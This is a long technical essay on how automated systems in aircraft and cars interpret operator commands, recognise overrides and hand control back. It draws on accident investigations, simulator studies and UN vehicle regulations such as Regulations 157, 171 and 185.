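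A simple display probably transfers best. On the diversion flight, the assistant could mark B as the inferred destination when the pilot begins to turn. A pilot who was only avoiding a storm could glance at the display and correct the inference. This still needs testing with pilots who are busy with other tasks.

### From speech to action

An operator can also state a goal aloud. The system then has to turn sound into words, words into a command, and the command into an action. DLR's *How speech recognition software can improve air traffic control* gives an example of an error in the first step. If software transcribes the "two" in "heading two six zero" as "three", the aircraft flies north instead of west.

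A system can recognise every word of a command and still get its meaning wrong. Air traffic controllers in Iceland sometimes tell a crew to resume normal speed "on conversion", meaning when the aircraft switches from one measure of airspeed to another, which may happen 20 minutes later. In *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues found that their software did not interpret this condition until they changed its rules. A correctly interpreted command can still fail when the system carries it out, for example if the system enters a new heading while the autopilot is in a mode that ignores it.

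Word accuracy is a poor guide to whether a system works. *FAA Updates Cockpit-Control Guidance for Touchscreens, Voice Commands* (Ryan, 2026) reports an example from draft US guidance in which a system recognises 93% of words but carries out only 65% of commands. Multi-word commands can produce such a gap. If each word independently has a 93% chance of being right, a six-word command will be entirely right only about 65% of the time.

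Helmke and colleagues separated errors of recognition from errors of interpretation by also running their software on transcripts that people had typed. These are the results for Icelandic airspace:

| Speaker | Word error rate | Commands extracted from recognised speech | Commands extracted from typed transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 2.9% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| Pilots | 10.4% | 71.3% | 88.3% |

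For controllers, most of the remaining failures occur when the software interprets what they said. Better speech recognition would help a lot with pilots, but the software would still miss more than a tenth of the commands, partly because pilots tend to shorten what they say.

In a simulation by Ahrenhold, Helmke and Muehlhausen (2023), software that updated radar labels from controllers' speech recognised 92.5% of commands and got 2.4% wrong. Wrong commands are more dangerous than missed ones, because a controller can easily see a blank label but may not notice a plausible wrong altitude.

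Accents can make speech recognition much worse. *ASTRA* (Chew, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports word error rates of up to 107.8% when off-the-shelf software transcribed Singaporean-accented aviation speech. The rate can exceed 100% because it counts words the software adds as well as those it misses or gets wrong. Training on local speech reduced the rate to 23.45%.

Language models can interpret more varied phrasing, but the usual scores hide dangerous mistakes. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that turns "descend flight level 240" into 250. A weighted average of the correct details still gives this answer 0.68 out of 1. The paper's score gives it 0.02 because it uses a geometric mean, in which one critical error can outweigh everything else. This score also agreed better with air traffic controllers' ratings of how acceptable the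 models' answers were.

### Readback

Pilots read instructions back to air traffic controllers, who check them and correct any mistakes. An assistant can likewise read back its interpretation of a request before acting on it. On the diversion flight, the pilot might say, "Take us to the nearest one." The assistant replies, "Divert to Airport B, short runway. Confirm?" The pilot answers, "No, the nearest with enough runway." The assistant replies, "Divert to Airport A. Confirm?" and changes the route only after the pilot agrees.

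A useful readback states how the system interpreted the operator's input. If the assistant had only repeated "the nearest one", the pilot would have heard their own words and approved the wrong airport. Software that checks pilots' readbacks also has to compare meanings rather than exact words, because a pilot may correctly read back "one one eight decimal seven zero zero" as "one eighteen seven".

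People don't catch every readback error. Between 1% and 2% of radio transmissions contain one, according to Helmke and colleagues. They cite earlier studies in which controllers caught 90% of these errors in en-route airspace, 63% in towers and 50% on approach. A pilot listening to an assistant that is nearly always right would probably miss some of its errors too.

Helmke and colleagues' detector found 81% of the readback errors in real recordings from Iceland. In trials with six controllers who produced errors deliberately, it found 80%, and 11% of its alarms were false. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in normal traffic, where errors are rare. If 15 of 1,000 readbacks are wrong, a detector that catches 12 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones will raise about 10 false alarms, nearly half of its total. Controllers may start to ignore a detector that is wrong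 so often.

*SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, built around a language model, that classified exchanges with 91.05% accuracy and corrected 96.63% of faulty readbacks. The test data were partly synthetic, so these figures are not directly comparable with the Icelandic ones. AVweb's *ForeFlight to Add AI-Powered ATC Transcriptions* reports that a commercial tool to show pilots live radio transcripts is in early testing, but its developers have not released accuracy figures.

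*AI is learning to fly airplanes* (Muntean, 2026) describes a test flight in which a system from Merlin Labs listened to a mock controller and replied by radio. The aircraft began to turn after the test pilot said "Authorize". That word approves whatever the system has understood, so the pilot needs to hear or see the new course before saying it.

Reading back every command takes time and adds to the talk in a busy cockpit. A developer of cockpit speech software told Aerospace America that airline pilots would rather hear a tone than a repeated command. A tone is quicker, but it doesn't identify the command the system recognized, so the pilot would also need to see that command on a display. The draft US guidance would require a manual alternative to every spoken command and give the manual control priority, so a pilot could correct a recognition error by hand. The section on regulation covers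 EASA's own objectives for speech.

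## How a system recognises that the operator is taking control

Giving manual controls priority, as the draft US guidance proposes, works only if the system can tell when someone is using them on purpose. A button press leaves little doubt about intent. Airline pilots normally disconnect the autopilot with a button under the thumb, and on an Airbus the same button gives sidestick priority. But a person surprised by what the machine is doing often pushes, pulls or brakes first. Many systems therefore also measure the force on a control, how far it moves and for how long.

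Once the operator's input crosses the threshold, the system may disconnect completely, turn off one function and keep the others, or give way only while the input lasts. Below the threshold, it carries on as before. Pilots have crashed after expecting one of these responses and getting another.

### Telling a bump from a turn

In this invented example, a driver's knee knocks the steering wheel of a car that is steering itself. Later the driver turns the wheel on purpose, but gently. The table gives the torque on the wheel in newton-metres:

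| Time (seconds) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee bump | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliberate turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With a steering torque threshold of 2 newton-metres, the driver gets control 0.2 seconds into the deliberate turn, but the bump also disconnects the automation. Raising the threshold to 4 newton-metres makes matters worse, because the deliberate turn no longer disconnects the automation while the bump still does.

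Adding a minimum duration separates the two. The system then counts an input as an override at time $t$ only if the torque $\tau$ has stayed at or above a threshold $\tau_0$ for a period $T$:

$$|\tau(s)|\ge\tau_0\quad\text{for all } s \text{ from } t-T \text{ to } t$$

With $\tau_0=2$ newton-metres and $T=0.3$ seconds, the bump is too short to count and the turn counts at 0.5 seconds. This minimum duration delays recognition by 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 8 metres. A designer could add a second threshold, such as 8 newton-metres with no minimum duration, so that a driver who wrenches the wheel in an emergency doesn't have to wait.

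Even this rule fails if the driver reaches into the back seat and leans on the wheel for a full second. Whether the system should yield depends on how likely the push is to be deliberate and on what each mistake would cost. If $p$ is the probability that the push is deliberate, $C_f$ the cost of yielding to an accidental push and $C_m$ the cost of ignoring a deliberate one, yielding is the better choice when

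$$p>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}$$

Suppose ignoring a deliberate push on the steering wheel does 4 units of harm. If the driver is watching the road, yielding to an accidental push might do only 1 unit, because the driver can straighten the wheel. The system should then yield when $p$, the probability that the push is deliberate, is above 0.2. If the driver is looking at the back seat, yielding to an accidental push leaves nobody steering. If that does 16 units of harm, $p$ would have to exceed 0.8, and a push from someone looking backwards is also less likely to be deliberate. The system should therefore require a longer or stronger push from an inattentive driver. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that drive themselves in motorway traffic, requires the threshold to vary in this way.

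### Eastern 401: a nudge that switched off altitude hold

On the night of 29 December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar approaching Miami noticed that the light confirming the nose wheel was down had not come on. They levelled off at 2,000 feet, set the autopilot to hold that altitude and turned their attention to the light.

A 15-pound push on the control column was enough to switch off altitude hold, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 1973 report. The autopilot stayed on, but it then only kept the nose at the angle where the push had left it. One of the pilots, perhaps the captain while turning to speak to the flight engineer, seems to have leaned on the column. The aircraft began to descend too gently for anyone to feel.

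An indicator on the captain's panel should have gone out, but the first officer's may have stayed lit, because one pitch computer disengaged altitude hold at 15 pounds of force and the other at 20. A push between those values would have left one pilot's panel showing a mode that was no longer in effect. The altimeters showed the descent, and a half-second chime sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet too low, but nobody reacted until the last few seconds. The crash killed 101 of the 176 people on board.

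The Board fairly blamed the crew for not monitoring their instruments, but that explanation is incomplete because the autopilot had also treated an accidental push as a command and changed mode with hardly any signal. The main changes afterwards addressed the descent rather than the push. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added automatic low-altitude alerts to controllers' radar. In 1974, after another airliner flew into high ground, it also required ground-proximity warnings on large airliners.

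### Nagoya: an autopilot that trimmed against the pilot

A higher threshold would have protected Eastern 401, but the autopilot on China Airlines Flight 140 did not disconnect even under a sustained, deliberate push on the control column. On 26 April 1994, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which commands a climb, while landing an Airbus A300 at Nagoya. The crew then engaged the autopilot with go-around mode still active. The first officer pushed the column forward to continue the landing while the autopilot tried to climb.

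The column moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilot could also tilt the whole horizontal tail, which has a stronger effect. As the first officer pushed the column, the autopilot tilted the tail from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees to raise the nose. For a while the two inputs roughly cancelled out, so the flight path barely showed how far out of balance the aircraft was.

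The crew could see the go-around indication, and the captain mentioned it to the first officer more than once, but they did not manage to cancel the mode. They had no equally clear sign that the tail was moving, because the sound that normally accompanied its movement did not play while the autopilot was on. After about half a minute they disconnected the autopilot, but the tail stayed where it was. The captain took over and eventually tried to go around. Full thrust and the tilted tail pitched the nose up by more than 50 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

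The autopilot's changes to the aircraft remained after the pilots regained the controls. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed three earlier incidents in which pilots had similarly struggled against the autopilot. In 1993, Airbus had offered airlines a modification that disconnected the autopilot if a pilot pushed firmly on the controls in go-around mode above 400 feet. China Airlines had put off installing it, and the French authorities made it mandatory after the crash.

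### Aeroflot 593: only the ailerons disconnected

A month before Nagoya, the autopilot on an Airbus A310 had partly disconnected in response to force on the controls. On 23 March 1994, a captain on an Aeroflot flight from Moscow to Hong Kong let his teenage son sit in the left-hand seat and used the autopilot to make a turn so that the boy would seem to be flying. The boy and the copilot then both put force on the control wheels, against the autopilot. After about 30 seconds, the force disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons, which bank the aircraft, but the autopilot stayed connected to the other controls and kept holding the altitude.

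The aircraft slowly rolled to the right. The pilots thought the turn was the start of a holding pattern, partly because the navigation display was drawing a new curved path. As the bank steepened, the autopilot raised the nose to maintain altitude, which slowed the aircraft further. By the time the crew understood, the bank was extreme. They lost control, recovered from one dive and then entered a spin. All 75 people on board died.

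The official investigation found that the A310 had no warning for this partial disconnection, although popular accounts often mention a warning light that the pilots missed. It also found that neither the flight manual nor the training had explained the disconnection properly. The copilot could hardly have felt it either, since the boy was also moving the linked wheels. The investigators named the captain's decision to let his son take the seat as the first cause, but argued that a proper warning could have alerted the crew in time.

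The FAA addressed the weaknesses revealed by both 1994 accidents when it rewrote its autopilot rule in 2006. New airliner designs must warn pilots visibly and audibly when the autopilot disengages, and the autopilot must not create a hazard when a pilot overrides it by force. The rule also requires the display to show mode changes, including the kind of silent reversion that Eastern's crew did not notice.

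### The 737 MAX: a pull that no longer counted

On earlier Boeing 737s, switches at the base of the control column cut off the electric trim motor when the pilot moved the column against the trim, so pulling back stopped the motor from trimming the nose down. Boeing bypassed this cutout for MCAS, the hidden function behind the two 737 MAX crashes, because MCAS was meant to lower the nose when a pilot was pulling it too high. When a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, the pilots' natural response of pulling back therefore did not stop the trim.

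Pressing the electric trim switch on the control wheel interrupted MCAS, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Each activation could move the tail by 2.5 degrees. If a pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees each time, four rounds would leave the tail 4 degrees further in the nose-down direction, even though MCAS had stopped for every correction.

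Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the captain of the Lion Air flight of October 2018 countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The nose-down trim built up until pulling on the column could no longer keep the nose up. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight of March 2019, the crew used the cutout switches, which stop all electric trim, but at their high speed the air loads made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. Flight data indicate that electric trim came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

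Both crews could see and hear the trim wheels turning beside their knees, but those wheels also move in normal flight. They also had a stall warning shaking the column, and speed and altitude readings that disagreed. The Lion Air crew's manuals had not told them about MCAS. Before the FAA let the aircraft fly again in 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the nose rises too high. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the tail, so that a pilot can counter it by pulling back on the column alone.

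### Override rules for cars

UN rules for cars distinguish an override, in which the driver's input takes priority while the system stays active, from a deactivation. Of the two main regulations, Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 kilometres per hour, when the driver may be watching a film. Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance, which the driver is expected to supervise. An amended version of Regulation 171 took effect on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025).

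Under Regulation 157, steering counts as taking control when it exceeds "a reasonable threshold designed to prevent unintentional override". The threshold must include a force and a duration. The system must also check whether the driver is looking at the road or mirrors or has turned their head toward the driving task. Manufacturers choose the values and justify them to the testing service. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four later supplements, and none of its summaries mentions a change to these rules.

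Regulation 171 limits the force a driver needs to override the system's steering: "The steering control effort necessary to override shall not exceed 50 N". On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is a torque of 9.5 newton-metres. The amended text, published by the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), keeps this limit and adds that a driver's steering input during a manoeuvre such as a lane change ends the manoeuvre, unless the input assists the manoeuvre or makes only a small correction.

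| Driver's input | Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Regulation 171, driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel and passes the threshold | Overrides the steering assistance, but the system may stay active |
| Braking harder than the system | Overrides speed control and starts a takeover request; also switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel | Suspends speed control; the system may resume by itself only after milder braking |
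| Accelerating | May override speed control and starts a takeover request; an override also switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel | Overrides speed control, which resumes afterwards |

Regulation 157 sensibly treats braking differently from steering. A driver may brake hard with both hands off the wheel, and switching the whole system off would then leave nobody steering the car. The system instead stops controlling speed but keeps steering, much as Aeroflot's autopilot gave up one control and kept the rest, and it must immediately issue a takeover request. Light touches on either pedal don't trigger this request, because UNECE requires a threshold for pedal input too. Using the indicator also triggers a takeover request, presumably because the driver is planning a manoeuvre that the system may not have planned.

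Regulation 171's braking rule has become more permissive. In the 2024 version, if the driver braked harder than the system was braking, speed assistance stopped until the driver took a separate action to restart it. The version now in the Official Journal of the European Union allows the system to resume automatically, and accelerate gradually to its previous maximum speed, if the braking slows the car by no more than 30 kilometres per hour in two seconds. That limit is an average deceleration of about 4.2 metres per second squared, which is fairly firm braking. After harder braking, the driver must restart the assistance, although the car may still help to keep its distance from other road users.

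The exception works well for a driver who brakes briefly to let somebody merge. It works less well for a driver who has seen a child near the road whom the sensors have missed, because the car may speed up again as soon as the driver lifts their foot. How hard someone brakes is weak evidence of how long they want the car to stay slow, and an attentive driver often brakes early and gently.

### When the car may resist

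According to the introduction to Regulation 157, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules include exceptions. The system may reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. While it is braking or swerving in an emergency, it may delay switching off until the danger has passed. After a severe failure, the manufacturer may use a different strategy, provided that the manufacturer declares it and the testing service assesses whether control still passes safely to the driver.

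Trautman's example of a panicking driver supports suppressing the driver's input. But suppression could be dangerous when a driver steers away from a pedestrian the car has not detected and toward a vehicle it has, because the car would detect only the danger of hitting the vehicle. Regulation 171's override rules contain no similar exception, which fits its assumption that the driver is in charge throughout.

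In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed replacing "override" with "deactivate" in Regulation 157's introduction, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). The new wording would better reflect the distinction between the two terms, but the contradiction would remain because the car may also delay a deactivation.

To prevent accidental deactivation, the off switch must require an action such as a double press or a long press, and the car must make sure that the driver is holding the steering wheel. Once off, the system must not switch automatically to a lesser form of continuous assistance, such as ordinary lane keeping. This prevents the situation Eastern's crew faced, in which an automatic function was still running but doing less than they thought.

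The boundary between the two regulations is becoming less clear. Regulation 171 already lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways under certain conditions. Further amendments, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), let the system start manoeuvres during hands-off driving and on other kinds of road. Norway's representative warned that this may bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. If so, a rule that lets a driver brake without holding the wheel may need the same precautions in both regulations.

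### When the operator does nothing

Train drivers have long had to keep holding a handle or pressing a pedal, and the train stops if they let go. Cars now use a gentler version of this. Under Regulation 171, the car must warn a driver who looks away for five seconds while travelling faster than 10 kilometres per hour. If the driver still doesn't look back, the car adds sound or vibration within three seconds. Within ten more, it must begin its response to an unavailable driver, which brings the car to a stop. That response can begin as late as 18 seconds after the driver looks away, by which time a car at 130 kilometres per hour has travelled about 650 metres.

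Drivers can defeat this kind of check by giving the system a meaningless input. The amended regulation therefore requires designs to prevent misuse such as tapping the wheel after a request to hold it. A tap shows that somebody is there, but not that they are ready to steer. Regulation 157 requires stronger evidence, treating the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and using a control, have each confirmed within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available.

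If a driver ignores a takeover request, the car can start slowing to a stop after ten seconds at the earliest. Even then, the driver can take control without exceeding the usual input threshold, just by taking hold of the wheel, if the car confirms that they are attentive. A hand on the wheel is much more likely to be deliberate after a request, so the system needs less additional evidence.

Garmin Autoland works on the same principle in small aircraft. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself when the pilot seems unable to fly. It then takes full control, chooses an airport, contacts air traffic control and lands. Another Garmin function, Emergency Descent Mode, brings the aircraft down when cabin pressure is abnormally low. If that mode stays on long enough, Autoland starts too, according to The Air Current.

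This apparently happened on 20 December 2025. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) describes it as the first use outside testing and training. Two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air out of Aspen, Colorado, without passengers, when it suddenly lost pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. They put on oxygen masks. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, told The Air Current that both functions then engaged automatically, and the aircraft landed safely near Denver.

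Neither pilot was incapacitated, although the aircraft's automated messages reported that they were. According to the aircraft's operator, Autoland started by itself and the crew chose to leave it in control as a precaution, though the headline of AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* can suggest that they switched it on. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* quotes the operator as saying that the pilots were ready to fly manually if anything went wrong. They could have taken over by pressing the autopilot disconnect button on the controls or the autopilot key on the panel, either of which cancels Autoland, according to Garmin.

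The pilots therefore gave no input because they consented, but the system reported that they were incapacitated. On this flight the mistake did little harm, because clearing other traffic out of the way was sensible in either case. A way to report "crew conscious, Autoland continuing" would tell controllers more, but a pilot's word is not always reliable after a loss of pressure. People short of oxygen can feel fine while their judgement fails, and the button that lets a healthy pilot take over also works for a confused one. By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one recorded real-world activation, so there is almost no evidence yet of how often pilots would wrongly cancel it.

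## How a car asks its driver to take over and explains why

Autoland takes control from a pilot who may be unable to fly, whereas a car that drives itself on motorways more often has to give control back, sometimes to a driver who has spent half an hour watching a film. The car signals this with a takeover request, which UN vehicle rules call a transition demand.

Britain's law commissions introduced the term user-in-charge for the person who has to respond to a takeover request. According to *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, this person must be able to operate the controls but is not a driver while the car drives itself.

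### From the request to stable control

Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 kilometres per hour when it detects roadworks that it can't handle. It sounds an alarm and displays a picture of hands on a steering wheel. The driver looks up, spots the roadworks, puts down a tablet, takes the wheel, checks the mirror for a gap and steers into the next lane. The car may weave a little before the driver steadies it. It travels about 28 metres for each second this takes.

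Researchers call the first part of the sequence the takeover time, but they disagree on where it ends. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found two main definitions. Under one, takeover time ends at the first physical sign of readiness, such as a hand on the wheel. Under the other, which the review adopts, it ends at the first deliberate input, usually when the driver turns the wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

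The time drivers take to touch the wheel varies little across situations, probably because grabbing it is close to a reflex. This time is therefore very weak evidence of whether they understand the scene. Their first deliberate input is better evidence, but a driver can turn the wheel 2 degrees toward a lane without having checked that it is empty.

Many studies measure how well people drive after taking over. Common measures are the hardest braking, the largest steering angle and the minimum time to collision, which is how close, in seconds, the car came to hitting something. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) also measures situation awareness separately, with questionnaires and eye tracking.

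### How long drivers take

The usual baseline for takeover times is a 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues, which collected 520 average times from 129 studies. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Individual times vary even more, and a minority of drivers take far longer than the rest, so a car that allows only enough time for the average driver will give many drivers too little.

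Takeovers in real cars can look much faster. Francesca Favarò and colleagues examined 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and the averages they give work out to 1.14 seconds. But these were test cars, with trained drivers whose job was to watch for trouble, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

Traffic can matter more than a secondary task. In a 2016 simulator experiment by Moritz Körber and colleagues, younger drivers took over in these average times:

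| | Light traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No other task | 2.58 s | 3.52 s |
| Phone conversation | 2.76 s | 3.66 s |

Dense traffic added about 0.9 seconds to the takeover time, and the conversation added less than 0.2. But a conversation lets drivers keep their eyes on the road, and Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road.

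The form of the request also affects how quickly drivers take over. In a 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, participants who were watching a video took an average of 2.42 seconds to take over after a purely visual request. Adding vibration reduced this to 1.88 seconds, but adding sound as well did not reduce it further.

Drivers use extra time when they have it, so a slower takeover isn't necessarily a worse one. In a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, drivers took an average of 2.07 seconds to take over when they had 3 seconds to respond, and 3.47 seconds when they had 11. They may have spent some of the extra time checking mirrors.

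### Is seven seconds enough?

The time between the request and the point where the car can't continue is the time budget. It has to cover the takeover time and a buffer for the manoeuvre itself:

$$\text{time budget}=\text{takeover time}+\text{buffer}$$

Many experiments have given drivers 7 seconds of warning since a 2013 study by Christian Gold and colleagues. The average driver needs 2.72 seconds to take over, which leaves 4.28 seconds to brake or change lanes. A driver who needs 6 seconds has only one second left. Studies in the review recommended 5 to 15 seconds of warning, and Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10.

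*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) tested the 7-second budget with 57 people in a simulator. The car drove at 100 kilometres per hour while participants did a memory task, tracking the position of a box on a screen. Three beeps and the message "Please Take Over!" then signalled them to steer around a crash ahead. Each person did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of memory-task difficulty.

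Nobody crashed, but traffic made every measure worse. Drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision, and they felt less satisfied and more at risk. The memory task also reduced the minimum time to collision and made drivers feel more at risk, but it did not significantly affect whether they felt they had enough time. So asking drivers whether the warning came early enough could miss some of the danger.

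Drivers did best when they had 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over, and Liang and colleagues suggest that longer buffers add little. The experiment is weak evidence for this. The time budget was always 7 seconds, so only drivers who reacted quickly had a long buffer, and no buffer could exceed 7 seconds. Those drivers may have reacted quickly because they were more skilled or the road was emptier, so slower drivers might not do equally well if given more time.

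Most drivers wanted a longer budget. Their preferences followed a straight line, where $T$ is the takeover time in seconds:

$$\text{preferred budget}=0.86\,T+6.14$$

Liang and colleagues propose that cars decide how early to request a takeover by predicting each driver's takeover time and adding 6.35 seconds if it is 3 seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is longer. This gives about 8.5 seconds for an average takeover. The rule matched drivers' preferences better than a fixed 7 seconds, with an average error 13% lower, but nobody has driven with it yet. It can also give a slower driver less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds in total, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds would get 8.4.

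Asking very early also has a drawback, because drivers who see no reason to take over may dismiss the request as a false alarm. One solution is to give a first warning to prepare and a second to act. In a 2025 study by J. Zhang and colleagues, drivers preferred a gap of 7 seconds between the two warnings, and with 9 seconds they paid more attention to their other task.

### What the request says

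"Please Take Over!" gives the driver an order but no reason. A fuller request could add the cause ("roadworks"), the location ("right lane closed") or a manoeuvre ("move left").

Telling the driver why the car is handing over control is most useful when the driver can't see the cause. If dirt is blocking a sensor, a driver who hears only an alarm may search the road for an obstacle that isn't there, or brake for no reason. When there is a hazard, telling the driver where it is saves them from searching for it. A suggested manoeuvre is the quickest kind of information to follow but the hardest to check in time, and it comes from a system that has just reached its limit. Suggesting a manoeuvre is safer when that limit is routine, such as the end of a motorway.

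Jeamin Koo and colleagues (2015) ran the best-known experiment on giving drivers reasons, though it did not involve takeovers. They had 64 people drive a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Before it braked, a voice told them how the car was acting ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), both or neither. People who heard only the "how" message drove poorly. Drivers preferred the "why" message and drove better with it. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

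This is probably because drivers can already feel the car braking, while "Obstacle ahead" tells them where to look. The result for both messages is awkward for manufacturers, because the message customers liked best was not the safest.

Na Du and colleagues (2019) studied how the timing of a car's explanations affects drivers, using 32 people in a simulator. The car explained its actions before it acted, after it acted or not at all. In a fourth condition, it gave an explanation and let the driver approve or reject the action. People trusted and preferred the car more when it explained beforehand, but their anxiety and mental workload did not change. The experiment measured attitudes while the car did the driving, so it doesn't show that explanations would help people drive better.

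Augmented reality can overlay the explanation on the driver's view of the road. In a 2014 simulator study by Lutz Lorenz and colleagues, a display coloured either the area to avoid in red or a safe path in green. The type of display did not affect how soon drivers took over, but it did affect what they did next. Drivers who saw the green path steered around the obstacle in similar ways.

Language models could write a specific reason for each request, but they could also give the wrong cause, as the driving models described earlier sometimes do. Robert Kaufman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such errors on 232 people in a simulated driving study. Faulty explanations lowered people's ratings of the car's driving ability, even though it drove the same way. People's trust depended more on the explanations than on the driving, so a plausible but wrong explanation might also lead them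 to trust the car more than they should.

### Preparing the driver before a request

A driver who has glanced at the road recently has less to work out when the alarm sounds. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024), 215 people watched entertaining videos in a simulator while the car drove itself. One group saw only the video, a second also saw a bar near it showing how uncertain the car was about the situation, a third had the video stop when the car was uncertain, and a fourth had both the bar and the stops.

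Interrupting the video led people to alternate between it and the road, and the effect was stronger when the bar warned them first. The bar alone seems to have made monitoring worse than no display, so telling people that the car is uncertain is evidently not enough if the video keeps playing.

*Buzz Buzz* (2026) uses vibration to inform busy drivers about road conditions. Drivers are less likely to mistake vibration alone for a takeover request because those requests usually combine several kinds of signal. But drivers may get used to ignoring vibration, which UN rules require in any takeover request lasting longer than four seconds.

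### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 sets out what happens after a transition demand:

| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Keep driving, show a picture of hands and a steering wheel, add sound or vibration, and stop films and other entertainment on its own screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthen the warning, including vibration or another signal the driver can feel if the car is moving |
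| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights and a more urgent signal |
| End of the manoeuvre | Stop, switch the system off and keep the hazard lights on |

During the minimum risk manoeuvre, the car should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 kilometres per hour, it would cover about 360 metres in the first ten seconds and another 160 metres while stopping. After the stop, the system is unavailable until the driver restarts the car.

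The car must stop in the safest place it can reach. UNECE allows speeds above 60 kilometres per hour only for systems that can change lanes while stopping, for example to reach the hard shoulder. Other systems stop the car in its lane, which avoids a risky lane change but may leave it stationary in traffic.

When the car knows about a limit in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the limit if the driver doesn't respond. At a constant 130 kilometres per hour, it must ask at least 520 metres before the limit. For an unexpected limit, such as missing lane markings, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem. After a severe failure, it may skip the ten-second wait and start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately.

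The car also asks the driver to take over if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. If the driver seems unavailable, perhaps asleep, the car first gives a separate warning. If that has no effect, the car must ask the driver to take over within 15 seconds.

Under these rules, safety depends less on the driver's response than it does in many experiments. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), the request comes 7 seconds before the limit, and the automation switches off there even if the driver has not responded. Under Regulation 157, the car must keep driving, and it must be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle. It needs this ability because the regulation requires a sensor range of only 150 metres at 130 kilometres per hour, a distance the car covers in just over four seconds. Simulator results about 7-second emergencies therefore apply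 more to serious failures than to ordinary transition demands.

The regulation allows the car to explain the request in text but does not require it to give a reason, though the car must show a visual signal for any failure that affects its ability to meet the rules. Yet its data recorder must store the reason for each request, in categories such as planned event, unplanned event, system failure and driver unavailability. If the car displayed even these broad categories, the driver would know whether to look for a problem on the road or in the car.

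### Draft UN Regulation 185

Regulation 157 covers only one kind of automated driving. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted much broader rules, which require automated driving to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The draft Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. It relies less on pass/fail tests than on manufacturers' safety management, documented safety arguments and monitoring of cars in use, according to a forum report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

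The draft calls a person who must take over on request a fallback user, and calls the handover a deactivation procedure. It also sets criteria for whether a user resuming control is "suitably engaged", including contact with the steering wheel and looking at the area relevant to driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises guidance proposed in April, which divides this area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. Looking at only one of these could be enough, depending on the situation. A driver reading the takeover message on the instrument display might then count as engaged without having seen the road.

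Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, want to tighten these provisions. Their September and October proposals, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would require a visual signal together with sound or vibration, stronger warnings if the user does not respond, and an end to in-car entertainment when the handover begins. Regulation 157 already has similar requirements. The proposals to add them here suggest that the draft leaves manufacturers more freedom in how a car requests a takeover.

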